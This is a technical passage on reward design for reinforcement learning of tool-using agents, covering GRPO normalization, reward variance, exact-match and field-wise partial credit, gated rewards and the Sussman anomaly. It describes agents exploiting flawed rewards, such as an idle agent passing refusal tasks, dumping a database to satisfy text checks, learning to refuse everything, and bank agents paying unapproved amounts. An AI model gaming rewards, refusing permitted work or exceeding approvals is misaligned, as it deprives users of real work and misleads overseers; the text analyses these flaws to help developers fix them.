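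Scale also matters when the reward has several terms. Suppose the shop adds 0.1 for a polite closing message, and only A and B write one. With a state score of 1 − d/5, the advantages of A to D are −1.57, −0.17, +0.87 and +0.87, much as before. With 1 − d/1000, they are +0.98, +1.02, −1.00 and −1.00. The bonus now outweighs the state score, so the agent learns to do little beyond writing a polite closing message.

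*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this problem for agents that receive an extra reward with weight λ. In a group where every rollout fails, both the extra reward and the penalties affect the advantage. Changing λ has a noticeable effect only when the two have spreads of similar size. If either spread is much larger, λ almost cancels out of the advantage. A term that is small in the total reward can therefore determine almost the whole update.

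Removing the division by the standard deviation doesn't solve this. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools with one reward for correctness and another for format, and averaged the results over five runs. Before training, the model got the format right 4.74% of the time. GRPO raised this to 76.33%, but GRPO without the standard deviation lowered it to 0%. Average accuracy was also slightly lower without the standard deviation, at 29.26% against 30.18%. Normalizing each reward separately did better on both measures, with 80.66% correct format and 32.81% accuracy. For a final-state score with added terms, separate normalization removes the accidental effect of units, so the developer's weights set the balance.

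A learned critic predicts scores in their original units, so its errors have to be small compared with the gaps between rollouts. A prediction error of 0.01 hardly matters when rollouts A and C differ by 0.8, but it hides a difference of 0.004. If tasks use different scales, the critic's training also favours tasks with large scores, because their errors dominate its loss.

### Low reward variance and slow learning

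A score can rank every final state correctly and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the reward over the outputs a model is likely to produce. When this variance is low, the expected reward barely changes as the parameters move, so the objective is nearly flat. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

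V^(−1/3),

where V is the variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold lower variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The proof also shows that the gradient can't quickly recover, because the objective's higher derivatives are small as well.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as the ground truth and compressed its scores without changing their order, so the compressed reward was still perfectly accurate. With all the rewards on a common scale, its variance was 0.111, compared with 0.256 for the ground truth and 0.314 to 0.630 for five less accurate reward models. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with the RLOO baseline, the compressed reward raised the true score more slowly than the less accurate ones did.

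After one pass through the data, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true score, while accuracy alone was negatively correlated with it. The average of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94. In longer runs, the gains from the imperfect rewards levelled off sooner, and the true score could fall. These experiments used chat responses, not databases, but the mathematics applies to any score at the end of a rollout.

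For final states, this is an argument for partial credit. If an agent completes the lamp order in 1% of its attempts, the exact-match score has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. The four scores of A to D under 1 − d/5 have a variance of 0.11. But extra variance helps only if it separates better states from worse ones. A score based on the length of the closing message would also vary a lot, but it would not separate them.

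### The dispute over the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the update for tasks whose scores lie close together. Liu and colleagues consider this a bias. When scores are either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is small if nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all succeed, so very hard and very easy questions get extra weight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), still subtracts the mean but removes the divisions by the standard deviation and by the length of the response.

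In experiments, Dr. GRPO matched GRPO's reasoning performance with shorter responses, especially when the responses were wrong. It removes the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of rewards at the same time, so these experiments don't show how much removing the standard deviation contributed. The shorter responses probably come from removing the division by length.

Bay and Yearick calculate that the extra weight for a question with success rate p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5%. On a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, they estimate that the division raises the share of the gradient from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. This isn't necessarily bad, because in their simulated training run with 6,000 simple prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on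 them.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards acts as an adaptive step size. They show that the variance of those rewards limits the curvature of the prompt's objective, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. When the variance is small, the curvature is low and a larger step is safe, and dividing by the small standard deviation provides one. In their experiments on mathematics problems, the division helped at 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically clear difference at 7 billion. The proof assumes scores of 0 and 1, a simplified model and prompts whose gradients hardly interfere with each other.

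Partial credit weakens the link between spread and difficulty. A group's scores may lie close together because every rollout got the same four fields right, or because the developer divided by 1,000. The standard deviation alone doesn't distinguish these cases from a task the agent has almost mastered.

### Small gaps and noisy scores

The division has its most extreme effect in a group of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that only the sign of the difference between the two scores then remains. The better rollout gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their scores differ by 0.5 or by 0.0005.

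Larger groups behave similarly when all scores but one are equal. The rollout with the different score gets an advantage of magnitude √(G − 1), however small the difference. Suppose a language model grades the wording of the note in the order row and gives four of five equally good rollouts 0.80 and the fifth 0.82. The advantages are −0.5 for each of the four and +2 for the fifth, the same as when only E completed the task.

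A deterministic comparison of database fields doesn't fluctuate like this, but it can contain a fixed error. If four rollouts all complete the order correctly but canonicalization misses a timestamp in one of them, that rollout gets −1.73 and the other three get +0.58. Dividing the distance by 1,000 to make the timestamp seem negligible doesn't help.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the reward variance. If the real gaps between rollouts are ten times smaller and the noise in the scores stays the same, the bound is a hundred times higher. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards amplifies signal and noise equally, so it doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio within a task. It does harm when tasks are mixed, because a task whose scores differ mostly by chance changes the shared parameters as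 much as a task with clear differences.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make training unstable when the standard deviation is near zero. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps, reports that small fluctuations in a tiny standard deviation caused sharp spikes in the gradient. To address this, it keeps the divisor above a lower bound.

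*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids dividing by the standard deviation. It trains a research agent that searches the web and inspects images over up to 75 tool-use turns. A language model compares the agent's final answer with the correct one and gives a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for incomplete answers. Repeated judgments of the same answer can vary slightly, so the team uses the leave-one-out baseline, which preserves the size of the gaps between scores. With two rollouts, scores of 0.80 and 0.30 give advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, while a gap of 0.02 gives only +0.02 and −0.02. GRPO would give +1 and −1 in both cases.

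The choice also keeps the other terms in their reward at their intended scale. For example, the agent loses 0.10 for repeating a search, and the team runs 16 rollouts per task. If all 16 answers earned the same score and one rollout had repeated a search, GRPO would turn the 0.10 penalty into an advantage of −3.87, while the leave-one-out baseline would leave it at −0.10. Tai and colleagues say they chose this baseline because the judge is noisy, but they don't test it against GRPO's, so its benefit in their setting is unmeasured.

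## Binary exact match

Of the five attempts at the lamp order, only E receives credit under binary exact match. The τ-bench benchmarks use this check, so they provide the best-documented examples of what it does well and where it fails.

### How τ-bench scores a conversation

τ-bench compares the agent's final database with the one that the reference tool calls produce. Some customers also ask for information, such as a price, and answering them changes no database. For those tasks, Zhu and colleagues explain, the program also searches the agent's replies for a required text. The score is

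R = R_db × R_text,

where each factor is 0 or 1, and R_text is 1 if the task requires no text. Because the factors multiply, a correct database can't make up for a missing answer.

The τ²-bench evaluator has more checks. OpenJarvis' *taubench*, which documents a program that wraps the benchmark, lists four: the database state, the tool calls, what the agent communicated, and assertions in natural language. According to the *tau2 bench* documentation, the `reward_basis` setting controls which of them affect the reward. Most tasks use few of these checks. Keren and colleagues note that the main reward usually leaves out the checks on actions and communication, and that researchers normally report only the final-state score.

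Each extra check catches some bad rollouts but makes success rarer. If an agent gets the database right in 10% of rollouts and tells the customer the required price in 80% of those, requiring both lowers its success rate from 10% to 8%.

### What exact match gets right

When every score is 0 or 1, the expected score equals the probability of success. Training on this score therefore directly raises the success rate, which developers report and customers care about.

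Exact match also gives an agent no credit for stopping partway. An agent that always saves the new address and status and then ends the conversation scores 0.4 every time under the partial-credit score 1 − d/5, but exact match gives it 0, the same as for doing nothing.

Finally, the developer doesn't have to choose weights. There is no need to decide how much worse it is to send a refund to the wrong place, as in C, than to damage another customer's record, as in D, because both fail. The agent also can't make up for one error with several correct fields. The drawback is that, in training, a rollout with one wrong field scores the same as one that went wrong from the start.

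### How often a group carries no signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. Suppose the agent completes a task with probability p, and G rollouts succeed or fail independently. All of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the group has zero variance with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With p = 0.02 and eight rollouts, this is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, because the first term is negligible.

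| Success probability p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 93.8% |
| 0.02 | 85.1% | 72.4% | 52.4% | 27.4% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Success rates drop quickly as tasks get longer, which puts long tasks in the upper rows. If an agent gets each required change right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes an order with five changes in 33% of its attempts and an order with 20 changes in 1.2%. The share of eight-attempt groups without a signal rises from 4% to 91%.

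Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured this share on a different kind of task, in which a model rewrites questions to help a search engine find a passage containing the answer. The binary reward depends on whether such a passage is among the top results. With eight rewrites per question, all eight failed in 18.34% of groups. In a test before training, rewards varied within only 6.5% of groups, so the other 93.5% gave no signal. If both figures describe the same groups, all eight rewrites succeeded in about 75% of them. This is plausible because searches with the original questions already returned an answer in the top ten results 83% of the time.

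The formula gives a much lower figure if it uses only the average success rate. At 80% for every question, it gives 17% of groups with no variance. But most of these questions were either easy enough for every rewrite to succeed or too hard for any. In the extreme case, an agent always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half, so it has an average success rate of 50% and learns nothing. The curve p^G + (1 − p)^G bends upward, so its average over tasks is never lower than its value at the average success rate. Developers should therefore measure the share of zero-variance groups directly.

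### Ways to get more informative groups

Doubling the group size G makes a group more likely to be informative, meaning that it contains both a success and a failure. But as Bansal and colleagues point out, it also doubles the number of rollouts. With a fixed rollout budget, larger groups don't produce more successes. At a success rate of p = 0.02, 64 rollouts contain 1.28 successes on average, whether the developer runs one task 64 times or eight tasks eight times each. The single large group has a 73% chance of being informative, while the eight small ones include 1.2 informative groups on average and cover more tasks.

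**Resampling.** A trainer can discard zero-variance groups and keep sampling until it has enough informative ones, as DAPO does. At p = 0.02 and G = 8, it needs 6.7 groups on average, or about 54 rollouts, to find a usable one. That takes a lot of compute when each rollout is a long conversation with a simulated customer. If the agent never succeeds, resampling continues until it reaches the developer's limit.

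Developers can filter tasks by difficulty by running each one several times before training and dropping those the agent always or never solves. This also removes some broken tasks. But if the agent solves a task 2% of the time, it has an 85% chance of failing all of eight trial runs, and the filter then discards the task along with the impossible ones. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires about 150 trials. The estimates also go out of date as the agent improves, and the tasks the filter drops first are often the ones developers most want the agent to learn.

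**Curricula.** Training can start with small tasks and build up to larger ones. For the lamp order, the agent might first change only the address, then also swap the lamp, and finally handle the refund. Each stage needs its own customer request and verified target. The targets for shorter tasks are easy to produce by replaying just the first few reference calls, but someone still has to check that each request matches its target. Success on the early stages also has to carry over to the full order.

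The opposite problem arises when tasks become too easy for agents. Gemini-3-Flash solved between 82% and 94% of the tasks in the domains of τ²-bench. Even if every task in a domain had the same success rate, between 20% and 61% of groups of eight would contain only successes. Keren and colleagues generated harder tasks, with vaguer and less cooperative customers and misleading records such as a fully booked flight on the desired route. The same model's success rate fell to between 28% and 61%, for which the formula gives at most 7% zero-variance groups. Such tasks take several model calls to write and check, and a vaguer request is more likely to permit an outcome that the target doesn't include.

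Developers can give an agent a **supervised warm start** by training it to imitate successful rollouts before reinforcement learning, so that p is higher when reinforcement learning begins. *EnvFactory* compares training with and without this step for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The scores below are percentages on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark.

| Model size | Before training | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
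|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 16.75 | 18.33 | 23.25 | 28.38 |
| 4 billion | 33.50 | 41.38 | 44.25 | 48.50 |
| 8 billion | 41.25 | 44.35 | 46.50 | 49.00 |

Combining imitation with reinforcement learning scored highest at every model size, and imitation alone beat reinforcement learning alone. On τ²-bench, the best method varied with model size. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 32.33% to 29.08%, while the combination raised it to 33.67%. For the smallest model, reinforcement learning alone scored 18.28%, higher than the combination's 15.11%.

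The warm start used 1,622 example conversations on top of the 953 for reinforcement learning, so part of the gain may come from the additional data. The reward in these experiments was also not a pure exact match, so they don't show how much of the gain came from having fewer zero-variance groups. The main drawback of a warm start is the work of producing the examples. *EnvFactory* has agents attempt each task several times, selects the best attempt and removes redundant calls. A replayable reference solution isn't enough, because it contains the tool calls but not the conversation with the customer.

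### When correct work fails

Exact match rejects valid work when a task has several acceptable outcomes and the target contains only one. Zhu and colleagues found an example in BIRD, a benchmark that grades database queries by comparing their results with a reference query's results. One question asks for the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, a reasonable query could return both or just one, but a strict comparison accepts only the result that matches the reference.

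The same can happen in the shop if the customer asks for any cheaper steel lamp, the shop sells two, and the target contains one of them. An agent that picks either lamp with equal probability fails half the time without making a mistake. Training rewards choosing one lamp and penalizes choosing the other, so the agent can at best memorize an arbitrary choice. Filtering by difficulty won't catch this task, because a 50% success rate makes it look ideal. Over 99% of its groups of eight rollouts contain both passes and failures, so it contributes far more updates than a hard but fair task. Developers should therefore read a few failed rollouts from a task of medium difficulty before keeping it.

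A changed environment also causes false rejections. Zhu and colleagues examined OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, and found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser. As a result, the benchmark underestimated a leading open-source agent's success rate on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

One solution is to write tasks with only one correct outcome. Zhu and colleagues judged that τ-bench does this, since each task has only one possible database state after successful completion. But real requests often allow several acceptable outcomes, and an agent trained only on single-outcome tasks gets little practice choosing between them. Developers can instead store several targets and accept a match with any of them, which works as long as they can list every acceptable outcome.

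When a task has too many correct outcomes to list, a program can check the conditions that all of them meet. *RetroAgent* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to plan how to make a molecule from chemicals that laboratories can buy. A plan succeeds if every branch ends in a purchasable chemical, whatever route it takes, and an incomplete plan earns no partial credit. Complete plans start with a reward of 1 and lose up to 0.3 for excessive searching, up to 0.3 for excessive length, and small amounts for faulty tool calls. Incomplete plans get −1, or −1.5 if the agent never made a valid tool call. The deductions for complete plans create differences in reward within groups where every plan succeeds, but most groups where every plan fails still have no variance.

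*EnvFactory* argues more broadly that neither the final database state nor a reference sequence of tool calls is enough to determine whether an agent worked correctly. Its examples are independent lookups, which an agent can make in any order, and parameters such as the maximum number of search results, which can vary without harm. These are good reasons not to require one exact sequence of calls. A final-state check already accepts such variations because lookups don't change the database, but for the same reason it can't detect whether the agent made the lookups at all.

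The paper's solution is to combine both kinds of evidence in one reward,

R = α R_traj + (1 − α) R_state − γ P_length,

where R_traj measures from 0 to 1 how well the agent's tool calls match the reference, R_state checks whether the final databases are equivalent, and P_length penalizes unnecessarily long sequences. The weights α and γ set the balance. Before training, the pipeline also marks arguments whose values don't affect correctness, so that a different search limit doesn't count against the agent.

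Suppose α is 0.5, the reference for the lamp order has four calls, and R_traj is the share of those calls that the agent made. Ignoring the length penalty, E scores 1 if it followed the reference and 0.75 if it reached the same state by a route that shares only two of the four calls. C, which made three of the calls correctly but sent the refund to the wrong place, scores 0.375. The sum therefore penalizes a correct but unusual route, unlike τ-bench's product of database and text checks, and it again gives credit for incomplete work.

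*EnvFactory* tested five values of α between 0 and 1 on BFCL, and α = 0.5 gave the best result, 41.38%. Using only the state or only the tool calls did worse. This result supports using both signals, but it doesn't show that adding them is better than requiring both.

### When idle work passes

In the original τ-bench, an agent that does nothing passes every task in which it should refuse the request. These tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. Zhu and colleagues note that the idle agent outscored an agent built on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the airline tasks. τ-bench also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent solves a task in all of k attempts. This usually falls as k grows, but the idle agent's score stays the same because it behaves identically every time.

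The text check has a similar weakness. In another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, an agent can supply the required text by printing the entire database. Adding the tasks that an idle agent passes brings its success rate to 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. If the required text is short, such as "4", a random reply may be enough.

An agent can struggle to escape the idle strategy in training. If 38% of the tasks in a set call for a refusal, an agent that correctly refuses half of those and completes 2% of the others scores about 20% on average. It would score 38% by refusing everything. The refusal tasks also provide most of the training signal, because nearly all their groups of eight contain both successes and failures, while 85% of the groups for the other tasks contain only failures. Early updates therefore mostly teach the agent to change nothing,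 whether or not it has read the rules.

Later versions of the benchmark have mainly corrected individual tasks. τ-bench Verified repairs tasks with errors, and τ³-Bench, which Barres dates to March 2026, includes further fixes from its users. Barres and colleagues say these fixes improve the evaluation's accuracy. However, correcting wrong targets doesn't help when the unchanged database is the right target. An idle agent still passes such a task unless another check counts toward the reward, and most τ²-bench tasks have no such check. The figures of 38% and 6% apply only to the original τ-bench, so each later version needs its own count.

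That count requires one run of an agent that ends every conversation immediately. Yet nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed reported no result for any trivial agent. For training, developers can require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why it can't make the change. They can also pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the rules allow, such as one involving a refundable ticket for the same flight. An agent that refuses everything then fails one task in every pair, so it earns no reward if the reward requires success on both.

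## Partial credit field by field

Field-wise partial credit checks each field separately and combines the results into one number, so C scores higher than A, which it does not under exact match. The developer has to decide which changes count and how much one wrong field should reduce the credit for the others.

### Recall, precision and F1

As before, Δ_gold is the set of required changes and Δ_agent is the set of changes the agent made. Here a change is a field together with its new value, so the overlap Δ_gold ∩ Δ_agent contains the required changes that the agent made correctly. The notation |·| means the number of elements in a set.

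- Recall is the share of required changes that the agent made: |Δ_gold ∩ Δ_agent| / |Δ_gold|.
- Precision is the share of the agent's changes that were required: |Δ_gold ∩ Δ_agent| / |Δ_agent|.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one: 2 |Δ_gold ∩ Δ_agent| / (|Δ_gold| + |Δ_agent|).

| Rollout | Changes made | Of these, correct | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
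| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A made no changes, so its precision is 0/0 and must be set by convention. The table uses 0. Although A made no wrong changes, setting its precision to 1 would give it 0.5 for ending the conversation under a score that averages precision and recall. Requests the agent should refuse need a different convention. They require no changes, so an agent that makes none should score 1 on all three measures, and an agent that makes any should score 0.

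Like the inclusion check, recall alone gives D full marks. If the five rollouts form one GRPO group, D and E both get an advantage of +0.93, and the update reinforces the damage as much as the correct work. F1 lowers D's advantage to +0.71 and raises E's to +0.96, but the update still makes D's behaviour more likely.

F1 also ranks D above C. The wrong refund method counts against C twice, once as a missing required change and once as a change nobody asked for, while the phone number only lowers D's precision. A shop owner may well think that damaging a stranger's record is worse. Side effects also lower F1 less on bigger tasks. A single one lowers an otherwise perfect F1 by 0.09 when five changes are required, but by only 0.02 when 20 are.

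### Matching tool calls item by item

Some well-known partial-credit rewards score the agent's tool calls and never look at the resulting state. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, compare the calls a model makes in one turn with the correct calls for that turn, and award points for three things:

- **Tool names:** up to 1 point for the whole turn. The score is the number of tool names that appear in both sets of calls, divided by the number that appear in either.
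- **Parameter names (keys):** up to 1 point per reference call, computed as the same kind of overlap.
- **Parameter values:** 1 point for each value that exactly matches the reference.

The program must first decide which of the model's calls corresponds to which reference call. It chooses the pairing that gives the highest total, which is the same assignment problem as pairing newly created database rows. This is called bipartite matching, because every pair takes one item from each of two groups. The program then divides the total by the maximum possible and rescales it:

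R_correct = 6 × (points / maximum points) − 3,

which runs from −3 to 3. A correctly formatted response adds 1 point. GRPO would cancel the rescaling if this were the only term, but the factor of 6 makes correctness count for more than format.

Suppose the lamp order takes three calls, all made in one turn: `change_address(order, address)`, `swap_item(order, old_item, new_item)` and `refund(order, amount, method)`. The calls have eight parameters in total, so the maximum is 1 + 3 + 8 = 12 points. C has one wrong value, so it gets 11 points and R_correct = 2.5. D makes the three correct calls plus `update_customer` for the wrong person. Three of the four tool names match, so D gets 0.75 + 3 + 8 = 11.75 points and R_correct = 2.875.

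D would lose no credit if it had damaged the other customer's record with a second `change_address` call, because the set of tool names would still match the reference and the other two sums run only over the reference calls. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) adopts the same formulas for a model used in online shopping and describes the matching as penalizing spurious calls. As written, the formulas penalize an extra call only when it uses a tool that the reference doesn't.

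Field-by-field scores can also give credit for the wrong tool. If the agent calls `cancel_order(order)` instead of `change_address(order, address)`, matching based on total points can still reward the correct order number. *ToolSample* (2025) prevents this by counting parameter names only if the tool name is correct.

Qian and colleagues also define coarser versions of this scoring. One gives credit for a call's parameters only if all of them are right, so C would earn 3 of 4 points. The coarsest gives credit only if the whole set of calls matches, so C would earn nothing. *MATCH* (2026) contrasts ToolRL's additive score with Tool-N1, which keeps the reward binary, and Tool-Zero, which changes how strict the scoring is as training proceeds.

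Scoring calls is convenient because the program only compares two lists. Qian and colleagues split recorded multi-step conversations into single steps and put the earlier dialogue into the prompt. But a call can match the reference and still fail when the tool runs, and an agent that reaches the target by another route loses points. A program can instead score states by matching rows, then comparing field names and stored values. The Shopee team does something similar when its model extracts data into a structured record. A program checks that the record is valid, that the required fields are present and that each value is correct, then combines the results into a score between 0 and 1.

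### Rules for combining fields

Once each field has passed or failed, several rules can turn the results into one score. The table shows the lamp order's score under six of them.

- **Average:** the share of required changes that are correct, which is the same as recall.
- **Product:** 1 if every required change is correct and there are no side effects, otherwise 0.
- **Gate:** the average, but 0 if there is any side effect.
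- **Completion bonus:** half the average, plus 0.5 if the final state matches the target.
- **Threshold:** 1 if at least 80% of the required changes are correct, otherwise 0.
- **Levels:** 0 for less than half of the required changes, 0.5 for at least half, and 1 for a full match with the target.

| Rollout | Average | Product | Gate | Completion bonus | Threshold | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
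| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the field scores gives the same result as exact match when every check is pass-or-fail. When checks give partial scores, such as text similarity, five fields that each score 0.9 have an average of 0.9 but a product of 0.59. With 20 such fields, the product falls to 0.12. A long record with many small imperfections then scores about as badly as one with a serious error.

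Under GRPO, when no rollout in a group reaches the target, the completion bonus only halves every score. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor, so the agent learns exactly what it would from the average. When E, which reaches the target, joins the group, it gets an advantage of +1.72, while C's drops to −0.06 and D's to +0.24. The bonus therefore removes most of the signal from incomplete work only when the group contains a complete solution.

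With a threshold, by contrast, C, D and E all score 1, so the agent has no incentive to correct the refund method, and once every rollout in a group passes the threshold, the group's scores have no variance. Using a few discrete levels avoids this if only a full match earns the top level. Discrete levels also remove small score differences that may be noise and that GRPO would otherwise magnify, but they produce more ties, such as the one between A and B.

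A gate suits errors that no amount of correct work should offset. It gives D the same advantage as A, −1.08, while C keeps +0.88. But D's negative advantage also discourages its five correct changes. And a gate penalizes one altered phone number as much as 900 damaged fields, so an agent that has already triggered it can do further damage without lowering its score.

### Gates in practice

*Learning What to Change* trains its tutoring agent with a gated reward:

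R = (1 − V) × (0.35 T + 0.35 W + 0.30 J).

T is the share of required effects that the agent achieved, such as saving an exercise file or changing a reminder. W is the share of workflow rules it followed, such as reading the source material before writing. J is a language model's grade for the teaching content. V is 1 if the agent committed a critical violation and 0 otherwise. Critical violations are edits to protected files, unauthorized changes to reminders or the knowledge wiki, unrequested or duplicate learning records, unsupported changes to a student's recorded mastery, and other unauthorized edits to the student's profile.

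Suppose a study plan achieves two of three required effects, follows every workflow rule and gets 0.8 for content. It scores 0.35 × 2/3 + 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.82. If the agent also raises the student's mastery level without evidence, the score is 0. The paper argues for treating these errors differently because an incomplete plan still shows the agent something useful, while a false mastery record distorts later lessons, however clear the explanation was. In one example, a student asks for help with conditional probability. The agent writes an accurate handout but then logs a learning event, which updates the student's profile even though the student has submitted no work.

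The gate checks every snapshot during the run, so undoing a violation afterwards doesn't restore the reward. The gate can also remove much of the signal at the start of training. Before training, 84 of 180 test trials had a side-effect violation, so a gate on every such violation would have set nearly half the scores to zero. Any differences in reward among the remaining rollouts then have to come from the graded terms. For evaluation, the paper uses a stricter product, in which a trial succeeds only if it passes the content assessment, satisfies all mandatory checks and has no critical violation.

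*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of 50 tasks at two simulated banks, also combines partial credit with mandatory conditions. Four models attempted each task eight times. In the 25 single-turn tasks, the agent receives one assignment and no further messages from the user. Its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, but failing a mandatory requirement sets the score to zero. In each of these tasks, the agent must make the correct main decision and complete the required actions, and these two criteria make up 50–60% of the score.

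Of the 800 single-turn attempts, 574 reached the right decision, but 173 of those didn't complete the required actions. The counts of zero, partial and full scores show that only the 401 attempts that met both criteria received any credit. Without this gate, a plain weighted average would also have given credit for the other 173 correct decisions.

Even with the gate, mean reward and the rate of full passes give different pictures of the same attempts.

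| Model, single-turn tasks | Zero | Partial | Full | Mean reward | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95 | 28 | 77 | 0.513 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 112 | 4 | 84 | 0.438 | 42.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 121 | 11 | 68 | 0.390 | 34.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71 | 19 | 110 | 0.638 | 55.0% |

Gemini has a mean reward of 0.513 but completed only 38.5% of its attempts, so reading the mean as a success rate would overestimate its success by a third. Gemini has a higher mean reward than Opus but a lower full-pass rate. The rankings differ because Gemini had 28 partial scores, which must have averaged about 0.91 to produce that mean, while Opus had only four. With 25 tasks, the two models' uncertainty intervals overlap widely on both measures, so neither ranking is firm.

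In the multi-turn tasks, a simulated bank employee answers questions, revises instructions and approves payments. Across nine tasks that Rupawalla audited, 41 attempts paid without approval or paid a different amount from the one approved, and all of them scored zero. In one, Gemini transferred $51,800 when the bank had authorized $43,650. In five others, Sol paid $20.47 less than the approved amount. A bank may want to forbid both errors, but a gate gives them the same score even though one is worse.

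### Why correct fields do not measure the work left

All the graded rules above treat each correct field as a step toward the target. This assumption fails when fields depend on one another. Suppose the shop's software sets an order's status to "modified" whenever someone saves a new address. Then B got two fields right with one call, and counting fields gives it 40% credit for making one of the three calls the order needs.

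One mistake can also make several fields wrong. In one Bank-World task, the agent has to divide $40,000 among three partners. In 15 attempts, the total was right but all three payments were wrong, by $165, $96.25 and $68.75. Rupawalla traces the pattern to a single $275 claim that the agents apparently left out of the calculation, so a field count treats what was probably one error as three.

A correct entry can even make the result worse. In another task, the agent has to credit a customer for two returns and charge the processing fees separately. In 23 attempts, agents credited a total of $14,942.09, with the fees already deducted, and then charged the $344.20 in fees again. The customer would have received the right total without the two fee entries, even though the task required them.

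Some correct changes prevent the agent from finishing the task. Suppose the shop locks an order once its status is "modified", so the agent has to swap the lamp and arrange the refund first. Then B can no longer reach the target, even though it has two of five fields right, while A can still reach it with none right.

### The Sussman anomaly

Researchers in automated planning have known about this problem since the early 1970s. Planning programs search for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal, and many goals consist of several subgoals, much as a target state consists of several fields. Gerald Sussman studied the problem with a block-stacking program called HACKER. According to *Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985), HACKER first treated the subgoals as independent, then tried to repair the conflicts between them.

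The example now known as the Sussman anomaly has three blocks. Blue sits on red, and green stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with red on green and green on blue. Only one block may move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

A planner that starts with "red on green" moves blue to the table and puts red on green. That subgoal is complete, but green can't go onto blue while red is on top of it, so the planner has to take red off again. A planner that starts with "green on blue" can achieve it in one move, but red is then under both other blocks, and the planner has to take the pile apart to reach it.

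The shortest solution takes three moves: blue to the table, green onto blue, red onto green. The first move achieves neither subgoal.

| State | Subgoals achieved | Fewest moves left |
|---|---|---|
| Start: blue on red, green on the table | 0 of 2 | 3 |
| All three blocks on the table | 0 of 2 | 2 |
| Green on blue, blue on red | 1 of 2 | 4 |
| Red on green, blue on the table | 1 of 2 | 3 |
| Green on blue, red on the table | 1 of 2 | 1 |
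| Goal: red on green, green on blue | 2 of 2 | 0 |

States with one subgoal achieved can be one, three or four moves from the goal. An agent that leaves all three blocks on the table scores 0, although it made the right first move. One that puts green on blue straight away scores 0.5 but is further from the goal than when it started. If both rollouts are in the same GRPO group, training makes the agent more likely to start by putting green on blue, which lengthens the task.

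*Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) describes a simple method that puts all the blocks on the floor, then builds the stacks. The method solves any Blocksworld problem, though not always in the fewest moves. Its first step undoes every subgoal already achieved in a partly built tower.

### Serializable subgoals

*Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) uses Korf's 1987 definition of serializable subgoals, which can be put in an order such that it is always possible to solve them one after another without violating an earlier one. "Red on green" and "green on blue" are not serializable, because whichever one the planner achieves first, it can do so in a way that forces it to undo that subgoal to achieve the other.

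Whether subgoals are serializable depends on how we describe the goal. Korf points out that adding "bottom block on the table" as a subgoal removes the conflict. The planner can then put the blue block on the table, green on blue and red on green, in that order, without undoing anything.

Even with the subgoal added, a simple count can give a higher reward to a state that is further from the goal. Red on green beside blue would score 2 of 3 with three moves left, while all blocks on the table would score 1 of 3 with two moves left. Counting from the bottom and stopping at the first error helps, because a block then earns credit only if everything beneath it is right.

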